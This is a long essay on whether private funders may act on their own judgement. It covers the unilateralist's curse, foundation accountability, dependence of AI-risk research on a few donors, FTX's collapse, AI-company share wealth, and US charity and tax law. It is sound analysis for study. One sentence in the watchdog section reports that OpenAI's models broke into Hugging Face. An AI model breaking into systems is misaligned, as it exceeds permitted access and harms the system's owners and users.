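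Some of these cases have little to do with the curse. Slaveholders' opposition to Tubman, for example, did not come from an honest, independent estimate of the common good. People may also remember successful rebels better than failed ones. But Semmelweis's case does fit the curse, since most doctors who rejected his advice presumably wanted their patients to live. Bostrom and colleagues reply that past societies may have been so hostile to independent thought that the curse pushed them in the right direction. They think science now rewards originality, so the balance may have changed. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is hard to say how much conformity would be right today.

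The curse is most dangerous where no institution is in place to catch overoptimistic decisions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, points out that many institutions already do this. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for testing despite signs of side effects, because later trials are meant to show how serious they are. The US Food and Drug Administration had to approve the contraceptive pill before it went on sale, which made McCormick's independence safer for the pill's eventual users, though not for the women in the early trials.

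Armstrong worries most about rare catastrophes, badly regulated industries and new technologies. In the 1920s governments had no effective way to control pollution, so nothing stopped companies from making leaded petrol. Experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous go through review, but he argues that reviewers developed their methods for ordinary laboratory risks, not for a small chance of a pandemic. By this reasoning, a foundation can back a vaccine that is unlikely to work on its own judgement, because others will test it before anyone sells it. It should be far more reluctant to act alone in funding the release of a gene drive or an attempt to cool the planet.

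Cooperation between funders also has risks. Bostrom and colleagues' 2013 draft gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses that any member could destroy by leaving. Society is better off if the bosses find it hard to work together. Rich donors who agree to act together also become more powerful, whether or not they are right. Harriman, Rockefeller and the Carnegie Institution all supported the Eugenics Record Office, which might have closed much sooner if they had disagreed about it.

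## Whether private funders have the right to decide

Suppose the shipowner's gene drive reduces malaria in three countries, as she hoped, but she never asked the people who live there. The last premise of the argument from good intentions, called standing, is that she had the right to decide for them anyway.

Hardly anyone thinks that a donor needs permission for every gift, but most objections to private funders' power are stronger when people can't refuse what is funded. Nobody in the three countries can refuse the gene drive the way a family can refuse a bed net or a student can turn down a scholarship, because the drive changes the insects where everyone lives.

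### Carnegie's rich trustees

In *The Gospel of Wealth*, Carnegie considered three things a rich man could do with his surplus money: leave it to his family, leave it to the public when he died, or give it away himself while he was alive. Carnegie preferred the third and wanted heavy taxes on large estates to encourage it. He thought the rich man should live modestly, treat the rest of his fortune as a trust fund, and spend it however he judged best for the community.

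Carnegie thought one large gift did more good than the same money given out in small amounts. His example was the Cooper Institute in New York, which the industrialist Peter Cooper had founded to educate working people. Carnegie wrote that if Cooper had paid the money out as wages, workers would have wasted much of it "in the indulgence of appetite".

An ordinary trustee follows terms someone else wrote, and the beneficiaries can sue if he breaks them. Carnegie's trustee appoints himself, writes the terms and decides whether he has kept to them. Carnegie offered only one outside check, public opinion, which can shame a rich man but can't remove him as trustee, though Carnegie expected the public to judge correctly most of the time.

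### The attack on the Rockefeller Foundation

In 1914, during a Colorado coal miners' strike, an attack on a miners' camp at Ludlow killed three women and eleven children. The Rockefeller family controlled the largest of the mining companies. According to History Matters' *In the Hot Seat*, a federal commission led by the lawyer Frank Walsh was already investigating labour conflicts and held hearings in Colorado after the killings.

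The Rockefeller Foundation, then about a year old, started its own study of industrial relations. The staff of the Commission on Industrial Relations (1915) obtained the letter inviting the study's director to take part. According to the letter, Rockefeller, as an owner of large industries, wanted the director's help. The staff concluded that the study was meant to serve Rockefeller's businesses. They also found that most trustees of the Rockefeller charities were employees of the family or of the charities themselves.

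The staff described such foundations as "subject to no public control". The Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations together had an income of at least $13.5 million a year, at least twice what the federal government spent on education and social services. The staff would have liked to abolish such foundations, but couldn't find a definition that would spare other charities.

Instead they proposed that any nonprofit with more than $1 million and more than one function should need a charter from Congress. The charter would limit its size, list exactly what it could do and open its accounts to inspectors. Before starting a new kind of work, the trustees would have to agree unanimously, inform Congress and wait six months.

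Four of the nine commissioners signed the staff's report. Five signed a milder one, written mainly by the economist John Commons, which recommended a full investigation before any new law. It argued that government had taken over much of its work from private pioneers, and that it would be a misfortune to ban private endowments unless they had plainly committed abuses. But it said the government should compete with foundations and never accept their money. Congress did not adopt the charter plan.

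Part of the staff's complaint was that the foundations owed their wealth to low wages and high prices, so it really belonged to the American people. *Rob Reich Responds* quotes a similar objection from Immanuel Kant, who asked whether a rich man's help deserves to be called beneficence if injustice made him rich. Such injustice is a reason to give the money back, but not all fortunes are gained unjustly. The people of the three countries would have just as much reason to complain about the gene drive if the shipowner had won her fortune in a fair lottery.

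### Power without voters or customers

According to Boston Review, the American judge Richard Posner called a permanent charitable foundation "answerable to nobody" and compared it to a hereditary monarch. A foundation has no voters or customers to satisfy, and Rob Reich adds that its grantees rarely criticize it, because they hope for another grant.

Larry Kramer, then the new president of the Hewlett Foundation, replied in Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* that this view of accountability is too formal. Nobody elects US Supreme Court justices either, but they care about their reputations and worry about how Congress might respond. Foundations have the same concerns and less protection from an angry legislature. Kramer wrote that he had found many freedoms in his new job but did not feel unaccountable.

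In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich accepts that reputation can restrain a foundation but doesn't welcome it. A foundation that fears embarrassment will avoid experiments that might fail, and according to his discovery argument, those experiments are the best reason to have foundations. The accountability Kramer describes also works mainly for people whom journalists and legislators listen to. A farmer in one of the shipowner's three countries may have no way to damage her reputation.

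Reich also objects to the tax relief donors receive. He repeats a story in which the financier George Soros ended a disagreement at his foundation by saying, "This is my money. We will do it my way." A junior employee pointed out that about half of it would otherwise have gone to the Treasury, and did not keep the job for long. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Reich calculates that in 2017 a $1,000 gift cost a donor in the top tax bracket $610. Other taxpayers in effect paid the remaining $390.

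That gives taxpayers a good reason to set conditions on tax-deductible gifts. But a donor can avoid the conditions by giving through an LLC. Rockefeller got no income tax deduction for endowing his foundation, since Congress didn't introduce the deduction until 1917, but Walsh's staff still objected to his power. Reich agrees that the very rich would still have enormous power without any tax breaks.

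His more basic concern is political equality, the idea that all citizens should have the same opportunity to influence public decisions. Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, is more comfortable with foundations that campaign for policies. Freedom of speech supports Brest's position, since donors have as much right as anyone to argue for what they want. For example, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, helped fund a California ballot measure against keeping farm animals in small cages. Their money helped the campaign reach more people, but voters decided whether the measure passed.

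Reich answers that a foundation's influence depends on the size of its endowment, so its voice is far from equal. This is a good reason to make donors disclose their campaign spending, and perhaps to limit it. Still, unlike a funder who pays for a campaign, one who releases a gene drive doesn't have to persuade people.

### Help that nobody asked for

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings looks at the relationships that giving creates as well as its benefits. According to *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, Open Road Media's summary of her book, she worries that philanthropy gives the rich too much influence in public life and puts donors in a paternalistic relationship with the people they want to help.

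Suppose two donors each have $1 million for the same village. One gives it to the village council. The other builds a clinic, because she is sure the council would spend the money on a football ground. The clinic may be better for the village, but the second donor has treated the villagers as people who can't run their own affairs, and next time they may ask for whatever they think she will approve of. Carnegie recommended this attitude. He wanted the rich man to do things for the poor "better than they would or could do for themselves".

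Something similar can happen to public institutions. In Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors*, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin warns that institutions may compromise their own ways of making decisions to win over a foundation. Walsh's staff noticed this in 1915, when several colleges gave up their religious affiliations so that their professors could qualify for Carnegie pensions.

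The blogger Scott Alexander thinks critics like these lose sight of the results. In Slate Star Codex's *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019), he estimates that the Gates Foundation may have saved ten million lives. He fears that if people criticize billionaires more for their gifts than for their yachts, billionaires will buy more yachts. Parents may also care more that a vaccine saved their child from measles than about whether it put them in an unequal relationship with Bill Gates.

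Alexander's reply is convincing for vaccines that parents want and can refuse. It is a reason to be careful about discouraging generosity, but it doesn't give donors a right to overrule the people they help. The second donor could have offered the village a clinic and let the council choose.

### Who chooses public purposes

The political philosopher Theodore Lechterman argues in *The Tyranny of Generosity* that citizens of a democracy should control their common affairs together, and that private giving can take some of this control away from them. This objection would remain even if everyone were equally rich. If a thousand people with ordinary incomes pooled their savings to dim the sunlight over their country, they would settle a question that belonged to everybody, even though none of them is powerful alone.

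Citizens can also choose to leave some matters to donors. Alexander argues that if voters support laws that favour philanthropy, then philanthropy reflects their will. That is a good defence of ordinary charity, but it is less convincing for the thousand people and their sunlight, because legislators who wrote tax rules for gifts to hospitals and universities weren't deciding whether a group of donors could change the climate.

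He adds that Gates had a 76% approval rating when Congress had 19%, and asks why it is democratic to move money from someone so popular to a body that most people dislike. But popularity doesn't give anyone authority. A patient might trust a famous surgeon more than their own doctor, but the surgeon would still need the patient's permission to operate.

In an exchange described in CSPO's *Can Philanthropy Save Public Science?*, the journalist Megan McArdle said she was comfortable with many donors following their own odd ideas, for much the same reasons she prefers markets to central planning. Jane Flegal, who works on climate policy, answered that philanthropy on a very large scale is "governance without legitimacy or accountability".

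Markets work well partly because people buy things for themselves and stop buying what disappoints them, whereas donors buy things for other people. The comparison between philanthropy and markets also works only if different projects can exist side by side. Ten foundations can support ten kinds of school, but a donor who alters the atmosphere alters it for everyone.

The CSPO essay contrasts two cases in which private organizations did much of the work. In Operation Warp Speed, the US government decided it wanted COVID-19 vaccines and paid companies to develop and make them. In the other case, donors, technology firms and private buyers created a market for carbon removal (taking carbon dioxide out of the air) and set its standards before the public had much chance to discuss who should pay or which risks were acceptable.

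The essay accepts that this may have been necessary in the short run. Its criticism of the early buyers may also be a little harsh, since a government can still regulate carbon removal or set different standards. Private funders who start a market leave more room for a later public decision than those who release a living organism.

### Living under a kind master

These objections don't fully explain what is wrong with unchecked power that its holder never abuses. The republican tradition in political philosophy, which is unrelated to the US party, offers an answer. According to Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A kind master may never beat his slave, but only because he chooses not to.

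If this is right, a funder's good intentions can't solve the problem, just as a kinder master doesn't make a slave any freer. Walsh's staff made a similar point about the financiers who controlled American industry, writing that even if these men had cared deeply about their workers, the workers would have been "the subjects of benevolent industrial despots".

Some philosophers, including Ian Carter, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a slave whose master is certain never to interfere has lost little or no freedom of action. But people who depend on someone's goodwill usually try to keep it, so they flatter and hide their doubts. Reich jokes that new foundation officers are surprised to become "the smartest and best-looking people in a room". Grant seekers don't speak freely to these officers, even though nobody has threatened the grant seekers.

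Republicans object to power that the people under it can't check, so their objection doesn't cover every case in which one person is at another's mercy. A patient under anaesthetic can't stop the surgeon, but the patient agreed to the operation, and a court can punish the surgeon for abusing that trust. The republican argument applies most clearly to a funder who controls something that others can't do without, such as the only supply of a vaccine or an AI system that a whole economy relies on. It is much weaker against a foundation that is one of hundreds supporting museums.

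### Whether governments have a better claim

Governments have misused technology on a larger scale than any foundation. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme to make them. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many for Biopreparat, which claimed to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths the authorities blamed on contaminated meat.

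Soviet citizens couldn't vote against the programme, or even read about it. The case is a strong reason not to trust every government with dangerous research, but it does little to support private funders' right to decide, because it shows how much harm people can do when they answer to nobody.

Elected governments have also harmed people who had no say. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, which it administered on behalf of the United Nations. Fallout from a 1954 test made islanders ill. American voters could replace the politicians responsible, but the islanders had no vote in American elections.

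Alexander argues that an extra dollar usually does more good when a donor spends it than when a government does. He points out that Moskovitz and Tuna helped people who were in jail only because they couldn't afford bail, while the US government spent about $100 billion a year on keeping people locked up. His climate comparison is weaker because it sets a five-year pledge against one year of spending. He says that a single $600 million gift from William Hewlett was almost twice the $369 million or so that he estimates the federal government spent each year on programmes aimed mainly at climate change. The pledge was worth about $120 million a year, and it came from Hewlett's foundation, long after he had died.

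Even where Alexander is right about the results, they don't determine who should decide, just as being a better parent wouldn't give someone custody of a neighbour's children.

Defenders of private giving also point out how small it is compared with public spending. *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts 2024 giving by the 50 largest US donors at about $16 billion and the federal budget at almost $7 trillion. But a small share of national spending can set the direction of a neglected field, as it did when a few donors first paid for research on the dangers of AI.

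Citizens can object to an elected government's decisions by going to court, demanding documents or voting for someone else, as Indians did in 1977 after the mass sterilizations. These remedies are often slow and sometimes fail. Private funders can't raise taxes or imprison their critics. A foundation that publishes its plans and accepts a refusal from the people affected may have a better claim to act than a dictatorship that does neither.

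### When nobody can undo the decision

Nobody can recall a gene drive once it has spread, so releasing one takes a choice away from everyone born later, whether a donor or a parliament decides. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for an amendment because it will bind people for a long time. A similar argument supports requiring unusually broad agreement before an irreversible release.

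Global decisions are harder still, because no government represents the whole world. If the United States cooled the planet on its own and the monsoon failed, an Indian farmer would have had no more say than if a billionaire had done it. But the Indian government could at least negotiate with the American one, and each, unlike a billionaire, could make promises on behalf of its citizens.

Waiting for agreement can also mean that more people die. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year. If the shipowner's gene drive would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a five-year delay would lead to 300,000 more deaths, and the people who died would not have consented to the delay. For someone who cares only about results, that would be a very strong reason to let her go ahead.

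However, it assumes that her forecast is correct. A real funder would know only that she believed it, and the people she asked to trust her would know no more than that. She could also start consulting people during the years of laboratory work, so that the consultation need not delay the release by much.

### Consent, compensation and public review

Individual consent works well for a drug trial, because people who refuse can stay out. Requiring it for a gene drive would let one person among millions stop the project, and people not yet born couldn't consent. Elected representatives could decide for everyone instead, but their agreement would mean less in a country whose rulers had rigged the last election. There, the shipowner would have more reason to ask local communities as well.

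Compensation suits losses that are limited and easy to price, such as a beekeeper's ruined season, but it works badly for large and lasting harm. The United States set up a $150 million fund for damage from its nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands. A tribunal there awarded more than $2 billion, and the fund ran out with most of that unpaid. Payment also doesn't make up for not asking, just as someone who takes a neighbour's car and leaves the full price on the doorstep has still taken it without permission.

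A public review comes closest to meeting the objection, as long as it can stop the project. The 1915 charter plan was an early version, since six months' notice would have given Congress time to pass a law against a foundation's new work. The CSPO essay suggests asking who chose the questions, who can object, and what happens if the public discussion goes against the funder's preferred plan.

If the shipowner holds hearings in all three countries but intends to release the mosquitoes regardless of what she hears, she is only announcing her decision. If she will accept a refusal from any of the three governments, she doesn't need a right to decide for everyone, and she can still pay for the research and argue for the release.

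## What happens when a field depends on a few donors

A funder who promises to listen to objections needs people willing to raise them. The people who know enough to object often work in the field being funded, so if one donor pays for most of it, they may have to criticize the person who pays their salaries. Their research may also come to reflect what the donor already believes, and it can stop suddenly if the donor goes bankrupt or loses interest. All three problems have come up in research on the dangers of advanced AI, which has depended on a few rich people for most of its history.

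### Who pays for research on AI risk

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants, lists about $550 million of giving in 2025, and Coefficient's $400 million is about 72% of that. The figures are rough, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving puts its total at $351 million, which would still be about 70% of all the giving listed if that total were reduced by the same amount.

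Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. Other funders are growing too, so Coefficient's share will fall to about 56%, based on the bulletin's estimates. The next largest funders are Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises rich donors, and the OpenAI Foundation.

Coefficient has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. Speed makes sense if dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, as Coefficient fears. But fewer people inside the largest funder can now catch a mistake, so it matters more whether outsiders feel free to point one out.

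### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, published the paper "Democratising Risk". They argued that one "techno-utopian" approach dominated research on human extinction, that it mixed moral values into its analysis of risks, and that its conclusions might make a catastrophe more likely. Many of the field's donors belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money or a career.

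Cremer (2021), in a post also titled *Democratising Risk*, wrote that the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers before publication. She said senior scholars had privately warned the pair that people could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy if they criticized the movement's central figures, and that some had tried to stop the paper from appearing. She added that she didn't know whether their fears were justified.

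Several funders replied publicly. One commenter wrote that whoever had predicted trouble "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, offered to help find money for detailed criticism of its ideas. Another reader thought the paper had met resistance because it covered too much and argued its points badly.

Cremer's post is therefore evidence that people were afraid, not that any funder punished a critic. But mistaken fear can still silence people, and a critic whose next application fails seldom learns whether the criticism counted against them. One grant-maker assured the pair that it would not affect "any funding decisions that I make", but he could not promise the same for his successor.

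*Doing EA Better* (2023), a long critique of effective altruism, appeared anonymously because its authors worried about their careers and future grants. They thought many others agreed but would not say so publicly. Nobody can count the people who keep quiet, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is.

Having more donors makes criticism less risky, even if each donor is just as easily offended. Suppose an institute publishes a report that gives each donor a 10% chance of leaving. With one donor, it has a 10% chance of losing all its income. With ten equal donors who decide independently, it still loses 10% of its income on average, but the chance of losing at least half is only about 0.2%. The protection is weaker if the donors share advisers or friends.

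### Research that follows the donor's picture

A donor can shape a field just by choosing which questions to fund. Young researchers then train in the topics that have jobs. Campos and Schiff think it is hard to overstate how much influence Open Philanthropy gained this way. By 2023, it had given $330 million to work on AI risk, paying for training, conferences, fellowships and new organizations.

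They also argue that the field's early leaders framed AI risk mainly as a technical problem for researchers to solve. People worried about AI founded institutes rather than building mass movements like those for climate change and animal welfare. Donors were only partly responsible, since many of the researchers they funded already saw the problem this way. But the field has few results that could show a donor to be wrong. A funder trying to prevent human extinction has no earlier cases to learn from, whereas an environmental funder can measure the carbon dioxide in the air.

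A similar argument has arisen in biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous outbreaks. In *Billionaires want to save the world. What's so wrong with that?* (Murray, 2023), Filippa Lentzos, an expert at King's College London, said that philanthropic money had "flooded the market" in her small field. She feared that a focus on pandemics that might kill everyone would distort policy, because many lesser outbreaks are far more likely. She has taken private money herself and thinks it can be useful.

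Defenders can reply that governments already pay for work on ordinary outbreaks, so a donor does more good by funding work on unlikely catastrophes. That is a reasonable way for one donor to spend money, but it becomes a problem when the donor's grantees make up most of the experts a government can consult.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving accepts that it has blind spots. It says it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile. A smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some of that work. Good Ventures also chooses not to support some promising projects, and Coefficient says conservative policy groups may be among them.

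### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the movement's other famous donor. In February 2022 his foundation started the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, the staff wrote that they planned to give at least $100 million that year and might give $1 billion. By the summer they had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for work on AI.

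FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Future Fund's whole team resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Its website listed about $160 million in grants by then, including money not yet paid. People who had hired staff or left jobs because of a grant had to find another donor quickly.

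Those who had already received their money risked having to return it, because FTX owed billions to its customers and the managers of the bankruptcy tried to recover what it had given away. The charity group Effective Ventures repaid $26,786,503, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had already passed on a $1.5 million grant, but it returned $625,000 from its general funds so that the charities it had supported would not face claims. In the discussion of *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, one recipient of a small grant reported giving all of it to charity after the deadline for claims had passed.

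A less dependent field might also have missed the fraud. Professional investors did, and a law firm that Effective Ventures hired found no evidence that anyone there had known about it. But the field was small enough that some people had roles on both sides of a grant, which left them poorly placed to ask awkward questions about the donor. Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund gave $15 million to Longview, whose advisers included the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, and MacAskill, who also advised the fund.

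Effective Ventures responded by checking donors more carefully and splitting its projects into independent charities. Cremer had called for broader changes in 2021, such as protection for whistle-blowers and more say for ordinary members over funding. *If EA community building could be net negative what follows* expresses surprise at how little the movement discussed her proposals after FTX failed.

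### The new money from AI companies

The field may soon have many more donors, but much of their wealth will come from one company. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. About half the staff take part in a donation scheme in which the company matches each share they pledge with one more, or with three for longer-serving employees. The company has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund.

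The table values these at the $83 offer price, using figures from Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has set no timetable for giving it away |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Most can't sell or give their shares for up to 180 days |
| Company's match of staff pledges | $46 billion | It depends on what staff pledge |
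| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | It isn't legally binding, and they may have to hold their shares for up to a year |

The total, about $248 billion, is more than the Gates Foundation plans to spend before it closes. Most of it may go to causes other than AI. But if the co-founders kept their pledge and gave away 5% of the money each year, a tenth of one year's gifts would equal everything the bulletin's funders spent on AI risk in 2025.

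Anthropic describes the co-founders' pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Their value also changes with the share price. In January, according to Fortune (2026), Forbes estimated each co-founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, so 80% of the seven fortunes combined was about $21 billion. On the second day of trading, an 8.5% fall in the shares cut about $14 billion from the first three rows of the table, roughly 25 times what the bulletin's funders gave in 2025. On November 23 the shares closed at $87.64, about 5.6% above the offer price. A charity that hires people when the price is high may have to lay them off when it falls.

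The donors will be more varied than these totals suggest, because thousands of employees can each choose their own causes. But the largest sum that anyone has actually set aside is in the Public Benefit Fund, an LLC that Anthropic owns outright and therefore controls.

### Watchdogs who live on the company's shares

Suppose an institute that tests AI models keeps a $50 million reserve in Anthropic shares, and it finds a serious flaw in Claude. If publishing the result lowered the share price by 10%, the institute would lose $5 million, so it would have a reason to stay quiet even if nobody at Anthropic threatened it. Selling the shares immediately would protect the reserve, but the institute's future gifts would still depend on donors who own the same shares.

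Something like this already affects the main funder. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, he and Tuna had moved their stake into an unnamed nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. That addresses personal greed, but if the nonprofit kept the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well, and a generous person can want that very much.

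Personal ties add to the conflict. Campos and Schiff compare the field to one in which environmental activists and oil executives are close friends, and suggest that such ties may discourage funders from backing work that is too hostile to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, which critics say sped up dangerous research. Defenders say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over safety.

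Defenders of this funding usually reply that few others would pay for the work. Coefficient estimated that donors gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024. If watchdogs refused all money connected with AI companies, many would shrink or close, and the companies would face less scrutiny. Some watchdogs do investigate the industry. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Coefficient's staff later recommended giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years.

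This is a good reason to take the money, but not on just any terms. A donor can sell the shares first, pay several years of funding in advance and give up any say over what the watchdog publishes. The Redwood case is also an easier test for a funder with links to Anthropic than a damaging report on Anthropic would be, because OpenAI is Anthropic's rival.

### Ways to share out the decisions

Funders can share out the money, the choice of projects, or both. The table compares six ways of doing so.

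| Remedy | Who chooses the projects | If the main donor fails |
|---|---|---|
| Several funders | Each funder separately | The others can continue |
| Independent regranting | People whom the donor appoints | All the grants stop |
| Endowment | The organization that holds it | The work continues |
| Public matching money | Small donors, whose gifts attract public money | The public share continues |
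| Lottery among qualified proposals | Chance, after experts remove weak proposals | Depends on who supplies the money |
| Citizens' panel | Residents, usually chosen partly at random | Only money already handed over is safe |

Having several funders helps with all three problems, and some organizations do have several. FAR.AI, a safety research group, raised more than $30 million in 2025 from backers including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient Giving reports that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source. It has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar. This encourages grantees to seek other funders, but Coefficient still provides half of the matched funding.

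Regranting gives more people a say in grants, but does less to spread control of the money. The Future Fund gave budgets to more than 100 outsiders because, as its staff wrote in *The Future Fund's regranting program*, large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. By mid-June 2022, these people had made 168 grants worth $31 million. The fund's own staff had chosen 25 grants worth $73 million, and could also reject the outsiders' suggestions. Both kinds of grant stopped when FTX collapsed.

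The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses outside panels to advise on money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organizations in 2025, about 86% of it for work on AI. The panels chose among projects, but Tallinn's concern about AI still determined where most of the money went.

An endowment gives a critic the most security, but it is expensive. An institute that draws 5% of its endowment each year needs about $100 million to spend $5 million annually. An endowment also protects bad research, as Mary Harriman's did at the Eugenics Record Office.

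Public matching adds government money to what ordinary people give. One version, quadratic funding, favours projects with many supporters. It adds up the square roots of all the gifts to a project and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. A hundred gifts of $1 bring a project $10,000, while one gift of $100 brings $100. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used this formula with private money, and has had to guard against people who split a gift among fake accounts. Matching also does little for a cause that most people dislike or have never heard of.

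A lottery protects critics in a different way, because nobody can mark down a qualified proposal for its author's opinions. Experts still decide which proposals qualify, so they could exclude a critic at that stage. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to award small exploratory grants since 2013, and most applicants who answered a survey accepted this use of a lottery. Their acceptance doesn't show that a lottery picks better research.

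Citizens' panels give people outside the field a say. Priya Shanker argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million attempt to reform schools in Newark, New Jersey, should have started by listening to residents and letting them help set priorities. She admits that nobody can know whether the pupils would have learned more if it had.

In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 residents of Austria give away €25 million of her inheritance, which they divided among 77 organizations. A similar panel could decide how to split money between AI risk and flood defences. But it would need expert advice to choose between technical research proposals, and most experts on AI risk depend on the same few donors.

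## What charity and tax law can enforce

A donor can drop a matching scheme or a citizens' panel at any time, but charity law is harder to escape. Money given to a charity no longer belongs to the donor, and the people who run the charity may spend it only on its stated purpose. US tax law adds stricter rules for private foundations.

### Keeping a charity to its purpose

The directors of a US charity must take reasonable care over decisions, put the charity's interests ahead of their own and keep to the purpose set out in its founding documents. They can draw reasonable salaries but can't share out profits. If they inform themselves and act honestly, judges rarely ask whether another decision would have been better.

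Changing a charitable trust's purpose is difficult, even for a good reason. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth about $10 million to help people in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. A takeover of the oil company then made the gift worth hundreds of millions. The San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, wanted to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, but a court refused in 1986. Courts can redirect a trust when its purpose becomes impossible, illegal or impractical, but usually not just because the money would do more good elsewhere. When they do redirect one, they look for a new purpose close to what the donor wanted.

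A charity set up as a corporation can often rewrite its purpose for future gifts, but the old purpose may still bind the money it already has. In 1977 a California court ruled that Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles could not stop running a hospital and spend the rent from its building on clinics instead.

The attorney general can demand a charity's records, sue its directors and ask a court to remove them. But many attorneys general have only a few lawyers to watch thousands of charities. Most are also elected, so they may hesitate to confront a popular local employer.

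England and Wales have a specialized regulator, the Charity Commission, which can open an inquiry, freeze a charity's bank account and remove its trustees. It can't take over the trustees' job of choosing grants. People with an interest in a charity can also sue, though they usually need permission from the Commission or a judge.

### Who else can sue

Until 1964, only the attorney general could sue to enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court allowed trustees and others with a "special interest" in a charity to sue as well, because one official could not police every charity. It still did not let the general public sue, to protect charities from harassing lawsuits.

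*Musk v. Altman*, a federal court order from January 2026 published on FindLaw, describes how California courts later allowed donors to sue as well. In 2005, for example, a court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, because the university had not hired anyone who met the terms of the gift. The wording of a gift matters because, according to the order, money given for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but money given to a hospital for medical research can.

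The people a charity is meant to help usually can't sue unless something sets them apart from everyone else. If a charity's mission is to benefit all of humanity, hardly anyone can meet that test.

### The rules for private foundations

In the 1960s, Congress investigated rich families who took tax deductions for gifts to their own foundations and then used the foundations to keep control of family companies. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 imposed penalty taxes on this and several other practices by private foundations.

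The 5% that a private foundation must pay out each year includes grants and the reasonable costs of making them. A foundation that falls short owes 30% of the missing amount, and a further 100% if it still doesn't pay.

The ban on self-dealing covers insiders, mainly the donor, close relatives, the foundation's managers and companies they control. Insiders can't sell to the foundation, buy from it or borrow from it, even on terms that favour the foundation. A donor can't, for example, sell it a laboratory at half price, but can take a reasonable salary for professional work.

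The 1969 law also limits a foundation's power over companies. According to govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 4943*, a foundation and its insiders together can usually hold no more than 20% of a company's voting shares. The limit is 35% if an outsider effectively controls the company. A foundation can keep up to 2% no matter how much its insiders own.

One important exception to the limit, under the Treasury's regulations in Chan Robles' *Title 26*, is for businesses that are substantially related to the foundation's charitable purposes. A business does not count as related just because the foundation needs its profits. A foundation whose purpose is to develop AI for the public could argue that its AI company is related, though the argument would be weaker if the company behaved like any other business.

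Congress added the other exception in 2018 for foundations that own an entire company. The actor Paul Newman had left his food company, Newman's Own, to his foundation, which was running out of time to sell it. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §4943*, the foundation must not have bought the shares, the company must pay the foundation its net operating income within 120 days of the end of the year, and the donor's family must not have control.

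### A foundation with too many shares

Suppose a private foundation has a $10 billion endowment in ordinary investments, and a founder gives it 40% of the voting shares in a technology company worth $50 billion. The company has only one class of shares, its business is unrelated to the foundation's purpose, and the foundation's insiders own none of its other shares. The gift is worth $20 billion, and the foundation can keep half of the shares.

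The foundation has five years to sell the other half, and it can't sell to insiders. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), can allow another five years for an unusually large gift if the holdings are diverse or the company's structure is complex. The foundation would have to show that it tried to sell but couldn't get close to a fair price. It would also have to send the attorney general its plan for selling the shares.

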